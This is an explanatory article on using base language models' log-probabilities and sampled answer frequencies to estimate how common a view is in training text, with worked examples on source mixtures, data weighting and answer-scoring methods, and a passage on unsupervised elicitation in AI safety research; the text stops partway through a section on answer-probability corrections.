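# Base-model log-probabilities and sampled answer frequencies as estimates of a view's textual prevalence

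## What the estimate is and why it is wanted

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict an enormous body of writing, which pushes its probabilities towards the patterns of that writing. The probabilities it gives to rival answers to a question therefore carry some information about how often writers gave each answer. Researchers can try to use this information to estimate how common a view is in text.

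Many people believe that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis, but the medical answer is that it doesn't. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put the question to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the reply was that the habit may lead to arthritis. That reply shows only which answer was most probable. The model's probabilities could have favoured arthritis by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

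### From a corpus to a number

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries.

In next-token prediction, the model takes the text so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a document. The documents make up the pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books, code and other writing that can run to several terabytes.

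A base model has had only this training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes it as learning the distribution of language in a large text corpus. The model therefore continues a prompt as such text tends to continue, whether or not the result is correct.

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. These products get very small, so researchers usually work with the logarithm of the phrase's probability, called the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

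Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model reads the knuckle question and the opening words "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you". It gives "may develop arthritis" a probability of 0.012 and "will come to no harm" a probability of 0.004. The natural logarithms are about −4.4 and −5.5. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to other wordings and to continuations that don't settle the matter, so the absolute figures mean little. The comparison is what counts:

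$$\frac{0.012}{0.012 + 0.004} = 0.75$$

That 75% is a readout: an estimate, taken from the model, of how large a share of the text sides with arthritis.

Sampling is the other way to get a readout. The model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it has a complete answer. A researcher who samples a thousand answers and sorts them might find 240 that predict arthritis, 80 that deny it and 680 that do neither. The sampled answer frequencies are then 24% and 8%, and the answers that predict arthritis are again 75% of those that take a side.

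The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draws are by raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a choice between two tokens at 75% and 25% becomes 90% and 10%. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Lin and colleagues generated their main answers at temperature zero, which suits a test of what a model will reply but gives no answer frequencies to measure.

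Most people only use models that have had further training. Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a request where a base model might continue the document. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the model towards responses that people prefer or rate highly, often using a second model to predict their ratings. Both stages move the model's probabilities away from those that best predict the corpus, so the estimate starts from a base model.

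### Text, people and truth

The readout is meant to estimate textual prevalence, which is the share of passages that assert a given answer among all passages in the training text that assert any of the competing answers. If 750 passages state that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and 250 state that it doesn't, the prevalence of the arthritis answer is 75%. Passages that only mention knuckles in passing don't count, and a passage that repeats the myth to debunk it counts as one of the 250.

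This differs from the share of people who hold the view, and both differ from whether the view is true. The three can come apart completely. Imagine asking how long a family must wait before reporting a missing person to the police. Suppose that crime novels and scripts make "24 hours" the most frequent answer in text, and that a survey finds most people would say "48 hours". Police in Britain and the United States will take a report straight away. A perfect readout would return 24 hours, a perfect poll 48 hours, and a lawyer would give neither. (The text and survey results here are made up.)

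How often a view appears in text often differs from how many people hold it, partly because people seldom write down what everybody knows. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) cites earlier work which found that explicit mentions of a "yellow banana" are rarer in corpora than mentions of a "green banana", even though most people expect bananas to be yellow. In the paper's own study of exam questions, a term's prevalence in a corpus did not consistently track how recognisable people found it. Text is also unrepresentative because a few people write a great deal, most write almost nothing that reaches a corpus, and websites copy one another.

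By contrast, what text says most often is often true. Zotos and colleagues took the answer options from factual exam questions, without the questions, and measured which option's subject matter appeared most in Wikipedia. Always choosing that option gave scores up to 9.0% above random guessing. This measures how much is written about a concept, which is looser than counting the passages that assert an answer. Still, if the common answer is usually also the right one, it will be hard to tell with an ordinary test whether a method finds true answers or just common ones.

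### Why not simply count

Counting the passages is better than estimating how common they are when the training text is available, but most developers don't publish it. Some, including Meta with its Llama models, release the model without the corpus, so outsiders can inspect the probabilities but not the documents the model was trained on.

Counting how often a view appears is hard even when the corpus is public. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, could study only models with public training data, and they judged it infeasible to analyse a whole pretraining corpus. From the largest, Dolma 3 (4.05 terabytes), they drew a uniform random sample and kept 473,837 English documents. Their classifier found a left or right political leaning in about 6% of these. That is plenty for a broad subject like politics, but a sample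 of that size might hold only a handful of relevant passages, or none, on a narrow subject like knuckles.

Then somebody has to decide what each passage asserts. Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents for their stance on eight policy issues, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. The language model they then used to label documents at scale had an average precision of 77% (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 88% (the share of real cases it caught). Searching for fixed phrases would take less work but be less accurate, since writers can express one view in many ways. Zotos and colleagues matched passages by meaning for this reason, so that "flu" and "influenza" would count as the same.

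A model has already processed all of this text, in every wording, and querying it takes very little compute. Varied wording is still a problem, because the model divides an answer's probability among the many strings that express it, but the problem now involves a few candidate phrases rather than terabytes of documents.

### The use in AI safety

Researchers are interested in the estimate largely because of a problem with supervising models. Developers train models with human labels that mark answers as right or wrong. These labels become unreliable as models take on work that people can't check, so researchers have looked for ways to get true answers from a model without labels.

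Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, offer a leading example, internal coherence maximization. It begins with a pile of unlabelled claims and searches for a set of true/false labels that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the pretrained model assigns to each label given all the other labelled claims, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions among the labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A high score means that the labels consistently follow one concept the model already represents.

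Labels that track truth would score well, but quite possibly so would labels that track popularity. Suppose each claim is labelled "true" if it is the answer writers most often give. Those labels may be just as easy to predict from one another. They also pass Wen and colleagues' logical check, which requires that two different answers to a question never both be true, because two different answers can't both be the most common one. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, has a similar weakness. It looks in a model's internal activations for a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy that condition. In the paper's experiments, such methods picked up whatever feature was most prominent.

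Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this danger on a wider range of methods. They took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to a solution chosen at random. When they noted in the prompt that a professor had reached the same number as one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points when they added extra punctuation and by less than 2 when they changed the grammatical tense.

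They also used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when they prompted explicitly for factual correctness, all but one family of methods produced labels that matched political leaning better. Some of their other data mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, about which a good method should be unsure. No method handled these tests reliably. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that one method, which feeds a model's earlier labels back to it as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

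Canavan and colleagues name human beliefs among the features that could stand out more than truth, but none of their datasets tests cases where a popular belief is false. TruthfulQA comes closer, with 817 questions that Lin and colleagues wrote to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high likelihood under the training distribution. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version produced an empty truism and the largest produced the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

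Their multiple-choice variant uses the same arithmetic as a readout. They computed the likelihood of every reference answer, then took the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than guessing.

They had good reasons to blame the training text. When they changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as usual, and rewording the original questions made little difference. But they inferred what the text contained and did not count it, and later results complicate the inference. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, reports that bigger models no longer do worse, apparently even among base models. If the misconceptions dominated the text, a better predictor of text should presumably lean towards them more. Perhaps they never dominated on many of these questions,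 or perhaps larger models have become better at recognising a quiz and predicting the kind of document in which quiz answers are right.

TruthfulQA is also a shaky test of label-free methods, because a method could score well on it by preferring cautious sentences. Wen and colleagues' method did as well on it as training on the true labels, but may not have done so by finding truth where popular belief points the other way. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version, but *judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that still separates true answers from false ones on that version, using six surface cues such as hedging, negation and length. An informal forum post, *How does an LLM explain it's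 unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, reports that label-free labels on the newer version separated fact from myth, but also careful phrasing from exaggeration.

A cleaner test needs questions whose popular answer is false and outnumbers the true answer in the training text by a known margin, with the two answers phrased alike. Lin and colleagues used questions whose popular answers were false, but they had to assume the margin. When the corpus is closed, a readout may be the only practical way to estimate that margin. This carries some risk of circularity, because the readout and the label-free methods both draw on what one model learned from its text. An error they share would go unnoticed unless someone had first checked readouts against text whose contents are known.

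## What training theory says the probabilities should equal

According to training theory, an ideal model gives each continuation of a passage a probability equal to the share of times it followed that passage in the training data. This share is close to textual prevalence but not the same, mostly because it depends on which passage comes before the continuation.

### Why the ideal probabilities are frequencies

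Developers train a base model by minimising its cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A token given 90% adds about 0.11 to the total and a token given 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

Suppose that the words "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you" occur 100 times in the training text. The next word is "risk" (arthritis) 75 times and "needn't" (worry) 25 times. The model gives "risk" a probability of $q$ and "needn't" the rest, so its average loss over the 100 occurrences is

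$$L(q) = -0.75\ln q - 0.25\ln(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ the loss is 0.69. At $q = 0.99$ it is 1.16, so a model that assigns almost all the probability to the majority answer has a higher loss than one that treats the two answers as equally likely. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 at $q = 0.75$, the only point where its slope, $-0.75/q + 0.25/(1-q)$, is zero.

The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. For a context $c$, let $p(w \mid c)$ be the share of its occurrences in which token $w$ comes next, and let $q(w \mid c)$ be the model's probability for that token. The average loss after $c$ splits into two parts:

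$$-\sum_w p(w \mid c)\log q(w \mid c) = -\sum_w p(w \mid c)\log p(w \mid c) + \sum_w p(w \mid c)\log\frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w \mid c)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text after $c$. It measures how unpredictable that text is, and no model can change it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every token. The total loss is the sum of each context's average loss, weighted by how often the context occurs, so it is lowest when the model matches the frequencies after every context. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) states, as a well-known property of cross-entropy, that the true conditional distribution is its unique minimiser for every context that occurs in the text.

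An answer usually has several tokens, but this changes nothing. Writing $n(\cdot)$ for the number of times a string occurs, the ideal probability of the two-token answer $w_1 w_2$ is

$$\frac{n(c\,w_1)}{n(c)} \times \frac{n(c\,w_1 w_2)}{n(c\,w_1)} = \frac{n(c\,w_1 w_2)}{n(c)}$$

The middle count cancels, as do all the intermediate counts in a longer answer. An ideal model therefore gives a phrase a probability equal to the share of the prompt's occurrences that are followed by that phrase. This is called frequency matching, and answers sampled at temperature 1 follow the same frequencies.

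These probabilities don't indicate how common the prompt is. An answer that follows the prompt in three of four passages gets 75%, and so does one that follows it in three million of four million. Researchers can't reliably recover the prompt's frequency from the logits either, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The blog post *What does a language model model?* points out that the loss determines the conditional probabilities but not the size of the logits. For example, adding 10 to every logit at one position doesn't change any of the probabilities.

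### What the result assumes

No real model has the capacity to match every frequency separately. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) shows that the number of contexts for which a model can reproduce arbitrary next-token distributions exactly is at most its parameter count divided by one less than its vocabulary size. For 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 70,000 contexts, while a modern corpus has trillions of positions. A model can approximate far more distributions than this, but only by using regularities that contexts share.

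The way models produce probabilities adds a little more error. A model condenses the context into a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than its vocabulary. Saunshi and colleagues show that the best such model is guaranteed to match only certain weighted sums of the true probabilities, not each one separately. A model also can't give any token a probability of exactly zero, so an answer that nobody ever wrote will still get some small probability. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that, for the same reason, a linear model with finite weights can approach the minimum loss but not reach it.

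The amount of text matters more. Almost any context longer than a few words occurs only once in a corpus, or never. If it occurs once, a model that fully minimised its loss on the training text would give 100% probability to whatever came next. This would match the corpus frequencies perfectly, but the readout would be useless. Researchers want the frequencies in the much larger body of text of which the corpus is a sample, and a model can only estimate those by generalising from similar contexts. So a readout is informative partly because the model has not memorised its training text.

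Generalisation matters even more for a prompt that the researcher made up, since the theorem covers only contexts that occur in the training data. A new prompt has no frequency to match, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the model's probabilities. They depend instead on which training contexts the model's parameters make similar to the prompt. These have a good chance of being relevant if the prompt is written like ordinary text, but could be unrelated if it is strangely formatted.

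Some theory suggests that common answers could get more than their share. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analysed recommendation systems built on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It found that small differences in how often items appear in the data can lead to disproportionate differences in how often the system recommends them. The data were shopping and viewing histories, so the result doesn't estimate how far language models depart from frequency matching, but it is a reason to test for a departure by training models on known mixtures of claims.

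### How the prompt selects the sources

Even a model that matched every frequency could give the wrong prevalence, because the frequency is conditional on the prompt. Writers on forums, in encyclopaedias and in health leaflets give different answers, and they also write differently. The wording of a prompt is therefore evidence about where the passage comes from. If the prompt affects the answer only through the source it suggests, then

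$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{sources}} P(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source})$$

The weights $P(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt})$ are the source mixture.

Take a corpus with 1,000 passages that take a side on some myth. Of these, 800 are forum posts, 70% of which assert the myth, and 200 come from reference works, 10% of which assert it. That makes 560 + 20 = 580 passages, so the prevalence of the myth is 58%. Now suppose that the researcher words the prompt like a quiz question, which makes reference text 90% likely. An ideal model would give the myth a probability of

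$$0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.16$$

The readout is 16%, which correctly reflects how often passages that begin like this one go on to assert the myth. A chatty prompt that made forum text 95% likely would give 67%. Depending on the prompt, the same model could return anything from 10% to 70%, and it returns 58% only if the prompt leaves the weights at 80 and 20.

Forum posts outnumber reference passages four to one, so the quiz wording has to be 36 times as common in a reference passage as in a forum post to make reference text nine times as likely as forum text. That isn't implausible for a phrase like "Which of the following". A prompt is neutral if it is equally common in the relevant passages of every source.

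A model lowers its loss by picking up these cues. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) treats training text as the output of many agents, each with its own beliefs and style. One example is the BBC, which writes formally and holds that COVID vaccines are safe. The paper groups similar agents into a "persona" and hypothesizes that a model infers the persona from the context and continues the text accordingly.

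Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated how much a model gains from this in a toy case. Each training example contains two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise both are filled in at random. A model that uses the first statement to tell which kind of example it is reading can predict the second one better. When there are many possible answers, the reduction in its average loss on the second statement approaches the binary entropy of $\rho$, which peaks at one bit when half the examples are correct. The "correct" answer here is the one that appears most often for its subject.

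They also looked for such clustering in real news articles whose event mentions had factuality labels. Two mentions from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and a reporter who writes that a strike did not take place isn't spreading a falsehood. Still, in their experiments with pretrained models, false statements in the context biased the predictions that followed, as expected. A researcher who opens a prompt with one popular myth should therefore expect a higher readout for the next one.

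Explicit source labels show the effect more directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models on documents that began with their web addresses, then put an address in front of test questions. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were 7.3% higher with factmonster.com than with 4chan.org. Adding a suitable address made little difference to a model with standard training, which has to infer the source from the writing itself.

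Labelled training has a drawback for readouts, though. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a document from a short prompt. The gap closed with longer prompts, but readout prompts are usually short.

In principle, one could account for the source mixture by taking a separate readout for each kind of source and averaging the readouts, weighted by each source's share of the relevant passages. In the example, readouts of 70% and 10% with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 recover the 58%. But those shares are hard to determine when the corpus is closed.

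### Weights that developers choose

The proportions in the training text are also not those of the web. Developers delete copies, discard pages that look poor and repeat the ones that look good. If training uses passage $d$ a total of $m_d$ times, then it counts $m_d$ times in the loss, and the share that an ideal model would reflect is

$$\frac{\sum_{d \text{ asserts the answer}} m_d}{\sum_{d \text{ takes a side}} m_d}$$

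The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of models with public training data, shows how much developers' choices change the training text. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, and simple filters cut these to about 38.7 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. They then scored the remaining pages for quality within each topic. In one example, the lowest-scoring 40% are left out and training repeats the top 5% seven times. The final mixture also favours science and software over other topics.

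The mixture repeats some sources and cuts others, including reputable ones. It contains more than four times as many tokens from mathematical web pages as the original collection, so many of those pages must have appeared repeatedly. Wikipedia and Wikibooks shrank from 3.69 to 2.51 billion tokens, about 0.04% of the total.

Other developers give copies some weight. For *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, they repeated web documents according to how many duplicates they had found, capping the weight at 10 for documents with more than 1,000 duplicates. Imagine a myth that appears on one page with 2,000 copies, and 20 separately written pages that correct it. The myth makes up 99% of these passages on the web, 5% (one in 21) after complete deduplication, and 33% (10 in 30) with *K2-V2*'s weights. An ideal model could give any of these figures, depending on how its developers handled duplicates.

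Quality weighting can have as large an effect. In the forum example, suppose the developers discard half the forum posts at random and repeat every reference passage seven times. The myth then accounts for 280 + 140 = 420 of 1,800 weighted passages, so its prevalence falls from 58% to 23% even though no new text has been written.

Many base models are also trained, late in the process, on text that is not ordinary writing. *Olmo 3* reports a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, of which about 14% is machine-generated question-and-answer text and another 6% is instruction data. Some of the questions come from Reddit threads that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote as multiple-choice quizzes. Strictly speaking, a model trained on such data is no longer a base model, even if its developers call it one. A copy saved before midtraining would be a better choice for a readout.

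### Completions, responses and events

Wagner and Abend (2026) raise a different objection in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that researchers confuse three distributions when interpreting the probabilities. The completion distribution describes how text continues. The response distribution describes what an agent trying to answer well would reply. The event distribution describes how likely things are in the world.

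Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin biased towards heads, without specifying by how much. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. If a model continues a sentence about how the coin landed, its probabilities reflect how people write about coins, and writers may mention heads more often than it comes up. If a user asks for a prediction, the ideal response distribution is 100% heads, because always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, while answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise is right only 52% of the time. If the user wants the probability, the model should reply "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction and recommend it for anyone who wants probabilities of events, though they concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated.

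To estimate a view's share of text, a researcher has to use the model's completion of a passage on the subject, not its response to a question about which continuation is common. Wagner and Abend compare the plain fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with an instruction to name the word most likely to follow it. After the fragment, "are" should get a probability close to its frequency in text. After the instruction, it should get nearly 100% if it is the most frequent next word, however narrow its lead. Similarly, a prompt that asks what people usually say about cracking knuckles should get "arthritis" nearly every time, whether 51% or 99% of passages on the subject repeat the myth.

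This applies to base models as well, because much of their training text consists of people answering questions. Suppose a thousand writers are each 60% sure that the habit causes arthritis. If each writes down the likelier answer, the arthritis view appears in 100% of the passages. A model that reproduces that figure has estimated textual prevalence correctly, but the figure is far higher than the writers' 60% confidence.

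Wagner and Abend argue that a model should not copy the public's errors when it has the scientific evidence. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80% said that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they weren't sure. A model that sampled its answers in those proportions would tell one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. They also argue that raw text isn't a fair sample of what the public thinks.

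### What people leave unsaid

Text is a poor sample partly because of reporting bias, the habit of leaving out the obvious. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, for example. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, which gives "green banana" 81% of the two phrases' combined mentions.

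They then asked people to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, and compared the ratings with text. Writers used a colour word in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, and in about 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour. The colour probabilities of the language models they tested, including GPT-2, correlated more strongly with the text than with people's ratings.

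*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, ranked "green" first when asked to fill in the colour that most bananas are commonly known to have. Large models scored almost twice as well as small ones at naming typical colours. They may have inferred the colours from indirect evidence, in which case their probabilities had moved away from what writers state. Alternatively, they may have estimated what writers state more accurately. "She bought a green banana" doesn't assert that bananas are usually green, and yellow may well be the majority answer among the few sentences that do say what colour most bananas are. Counting colour phrases can't show which explanation is correct.

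On disputed questions, people who hold the unusual view often have more reason to write about it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people think the Earth is round and 100 think it is flat. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second each publish one passage stating their view, there will be 9 passages for a round Earth and 20 for a flat one. A view held by 10% of people would then appear in 69% of the passages.

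Much of the objection doesn't apply when the researcher wants to measure text. Textual prevalence is a fact about passages, so the estimate should reflect that people who take a round Earth for granted rarely write that it is round. Wagner and Abend themselves treat a pretrained model that continues plain text as the right tool for the completion distribution. They object to using its probabilities for something else.

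The reply also applies to the weights developers assign to their training data, but only for some purposes. A researcher testing whether a label-free method has learned popularity instead of truth needs to know what was common in the training text, counting repeated pages. But someone studying what the public reads online needs the web's own proportions, so the weights remain a source of error.

The source mixture is harder to dismiss. In the forum example, 16% and 58% are both accurate figures about text, but only one is the prevalence of the myth. Knowing that the readout concerns text doesn't help us choose a prompt that returns the right figure.

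Writers who debunk a myth often state it first, so a passage can also contain a claim without endorsing it. Of the 1,000 passages in the forum example, 420 reject the myth. If a quarter of those open by stating it, a prompt that leads into the opening statement will be followed by the myth in 580 + 105 = 685 passages, and an ideal model will give it a probability of about 69%, although its prevalence is 58%. The log-probability of a short phrase doesn't separate those 105 passages from the sincere ones, but researchers can tell them apart by sampling answers long enough to include the correction.

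## How answers are scored and sampled

Researchers have five common ways to use a model's probabilities to compare answers. Most come from multiple-choice testing, where a method succeeds if the right option gets the highest score. Estimating a view's prevalence also requires the sizes of the scores to be right, so a correction that improves test results can make the estimate less accurate.

### Option letters

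In the simplest procedure, the researcher lists the answers as options A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys, to compare models' answers with the public's. If $\ell_o$ is the log-probability of letter $o$, they estimated the share of each option as

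$$D(o) = \frac{e^{\ell_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\ell_{o'}}}$$

The sum covers every letter except the one for "Refused", whose share was calculated separately. An option such as "not sure" can be handled the same way in a readout.

Many commercial interfaces return only the most probable tokens, so a letter may be missing from the list. Its probability can't exceed whatever is left over after the returned tokens. It also can't exceed the smallest returned probability, or it would have made the list. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter the smaller of these two limits. With $p_k$ for the probabilities of the returned tokens,

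$$P(\text{missing letter}) \le \min\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k,\ \min_k p_k\Big)$$

Suppose an interface returns the 20 most probable tokens, including A at 0.50 and B at 0.20. The 20 probabilities add up to 0.97, and the smallest is 0.002. C is missing, so it gets 0.002, the highest probability it could have. After renormalising over the answer options, C's share is at most 0.3%.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) adapts this to several missing letters. It divides the leftover probability equally among the missing letters and caps each share at the smallest probability of any returned letter. In the example that cap is 0.20, so C would get the whole leftover 0.03, or 4% of the total. As the paper points out, an equal division doesn't bound any option's true probability. For a fringe view, the choice between 0.3% and 4% could affect the estimate more than anything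 else.

Renormalising can also hide a failed prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both the raw probability of the chosen letter and its share among the answer letters, and both are worth recording. If the answer letters together have a probability of 0.03, a share of 70% describes only the 3% of the model's continuations that begin with one of them.

Small base models often fail in this way. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of testing base models during training, looking for scores that rise steadily, are clearly distinguishable from chance and rank models consistently. For models with 2 billion parameters, option letters won 20% of their comparisons with other formats, while scoring the full text of each answer won 76%. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 38% and 61%.

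A larger model may match letters to options well, but its letter probabilities can still be a poor estimate of a view's prevalence in text. A passage that lists options and then gives a letter is usually a quiz with its answer key, so the letter's probability mostly reflects what answer keys contain. This probability can also depend on the order of the options.

### Whole answers and their many wordings

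Alternatively, the researcher leaves out the options and scores each answer as a continuation of the prompt, as in the knuckle example. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a prompt $x$, the score is

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Qian and colleagues note that, of the three usual scores, only this raw one yields true probabilities. The other two adjust for length or for how likely the answer is without the question.

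Each score belongs to a single string, but a view can be expressed by many strings. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that such scores conflate how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is the right idea but isn't an option, and the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle". They also report that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

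This is surface-form splitting, and it can reverse a readout. Suppose that view A has one wording, with a probability of 0.30, and view B has five wordings at 0.08 each. A researcher who scores one wording of each view gets 0.30/0.38, or 79%, for A. Adding up the wordings gives B a probability of 0.40 and cuts A's share to 0.30/0.70, or 43%. The sums are the right comparison, because prevalence counts every passage that asserts a view, however the writer phrases it. For a view $V$,

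$$P(V \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V} P(w \mid x)$$

where $w$ runs over all its wordings. Scoring single strings favours whichever view has fewer paraphrases. That may often be the myth, since a myth tends to have a stock phrase while people can deny it in any number of ways.

Adding the probabilities of "United States" and "United States of America" double-counts every passage that continues with the longer name, because that passage also continues with the shorter one. The researcher can avoid this by scoring each answer together with the full stop that ends it.

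Nobody can list every wording of an answer, but the effect of the unlisted ones has a limit. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, add up the probability of all the listed strings and treat the remainder as the most that splitting could have taken. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, splitting can't have changed which one came first. For example, if the listed strings are "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10, and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first even if all of it belonged to other wordings of "puddle".

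The same reasoning puts limits on a view's share. If the listed wordings of two views have total probabilities $a$ and $b$, the first view's true share lies between $a$ and $1 - b$. With all six wordings listed, A's share is between 30% and 60%. But base models usually give most of their probability to text that takes no side, which makes these limits almost uninformative. In the knuckle example, where the two answers had probabilities of 0.012 and 0.004, the limits are 1.2% and 99.6%. The researcher needs to know which other text has the remaining probability, and scoring can't show this.

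Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt, with a couple of solved examples, moves most of the probability onto the listed strings. For instruction-tuned models with two examples, splitting could have affected at most 5% of predictions. But some base models, including GPT-3 curie, became substantially less accurate when the prompt contained the options. Listing the options also turns a readout passage back into a quiz.

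### Dividing by length

Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. A common remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Exponentiating this gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' answers back to training data, uses that mean to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. Other researchers divide by the number of characters or bytes instead. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, which documents a widely used test suite, recommends bytes because the result then doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

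A per-token average does not track how often people write an answer. If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.30 and a six-token answer has a probability of 0.10, the first is three times as common. But their geometric means are $0.30^{1/2} = 0.55$ and $0.10^{1/6} = 0.68$, so length normalisation ranks the rarer answer first and raises its share from 25% to 55%.

This happens because many tokens in a long phrase are nearly certain once the phrase has begun. After "United States of", the word "America" barely changes the sum but raises the average. *LBR* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, discusses the same problem with item titles and calls these near-certain tokens "ghost tokens". In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects on multiple-choice tests and favours longer answers. His alternative starts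 from an explicit assumption about how long answers usually are. It reduced the bias on those tests, but like dividing by length, it adjusts the model's probabilities for something other than how often the answer occurs.

None of this is needed for a readout. A long answer has a low probability because writers seldom produce that exact string, and the remedy is to add the probabilities of the view's other wordings. Qian and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of characters, which won 55% of their comparisons among the 2-billion-parameter models. But they wanted a steady signal of training progress, and a score that rises smoothly through training can still give the wrong ratio between two views.

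### Correcting for how likely the answer is anyway

Another correction divides the answer's probability by its probability after a prompt $x_0$ that leaves out the question:

$$s(a) = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid x_0)$$

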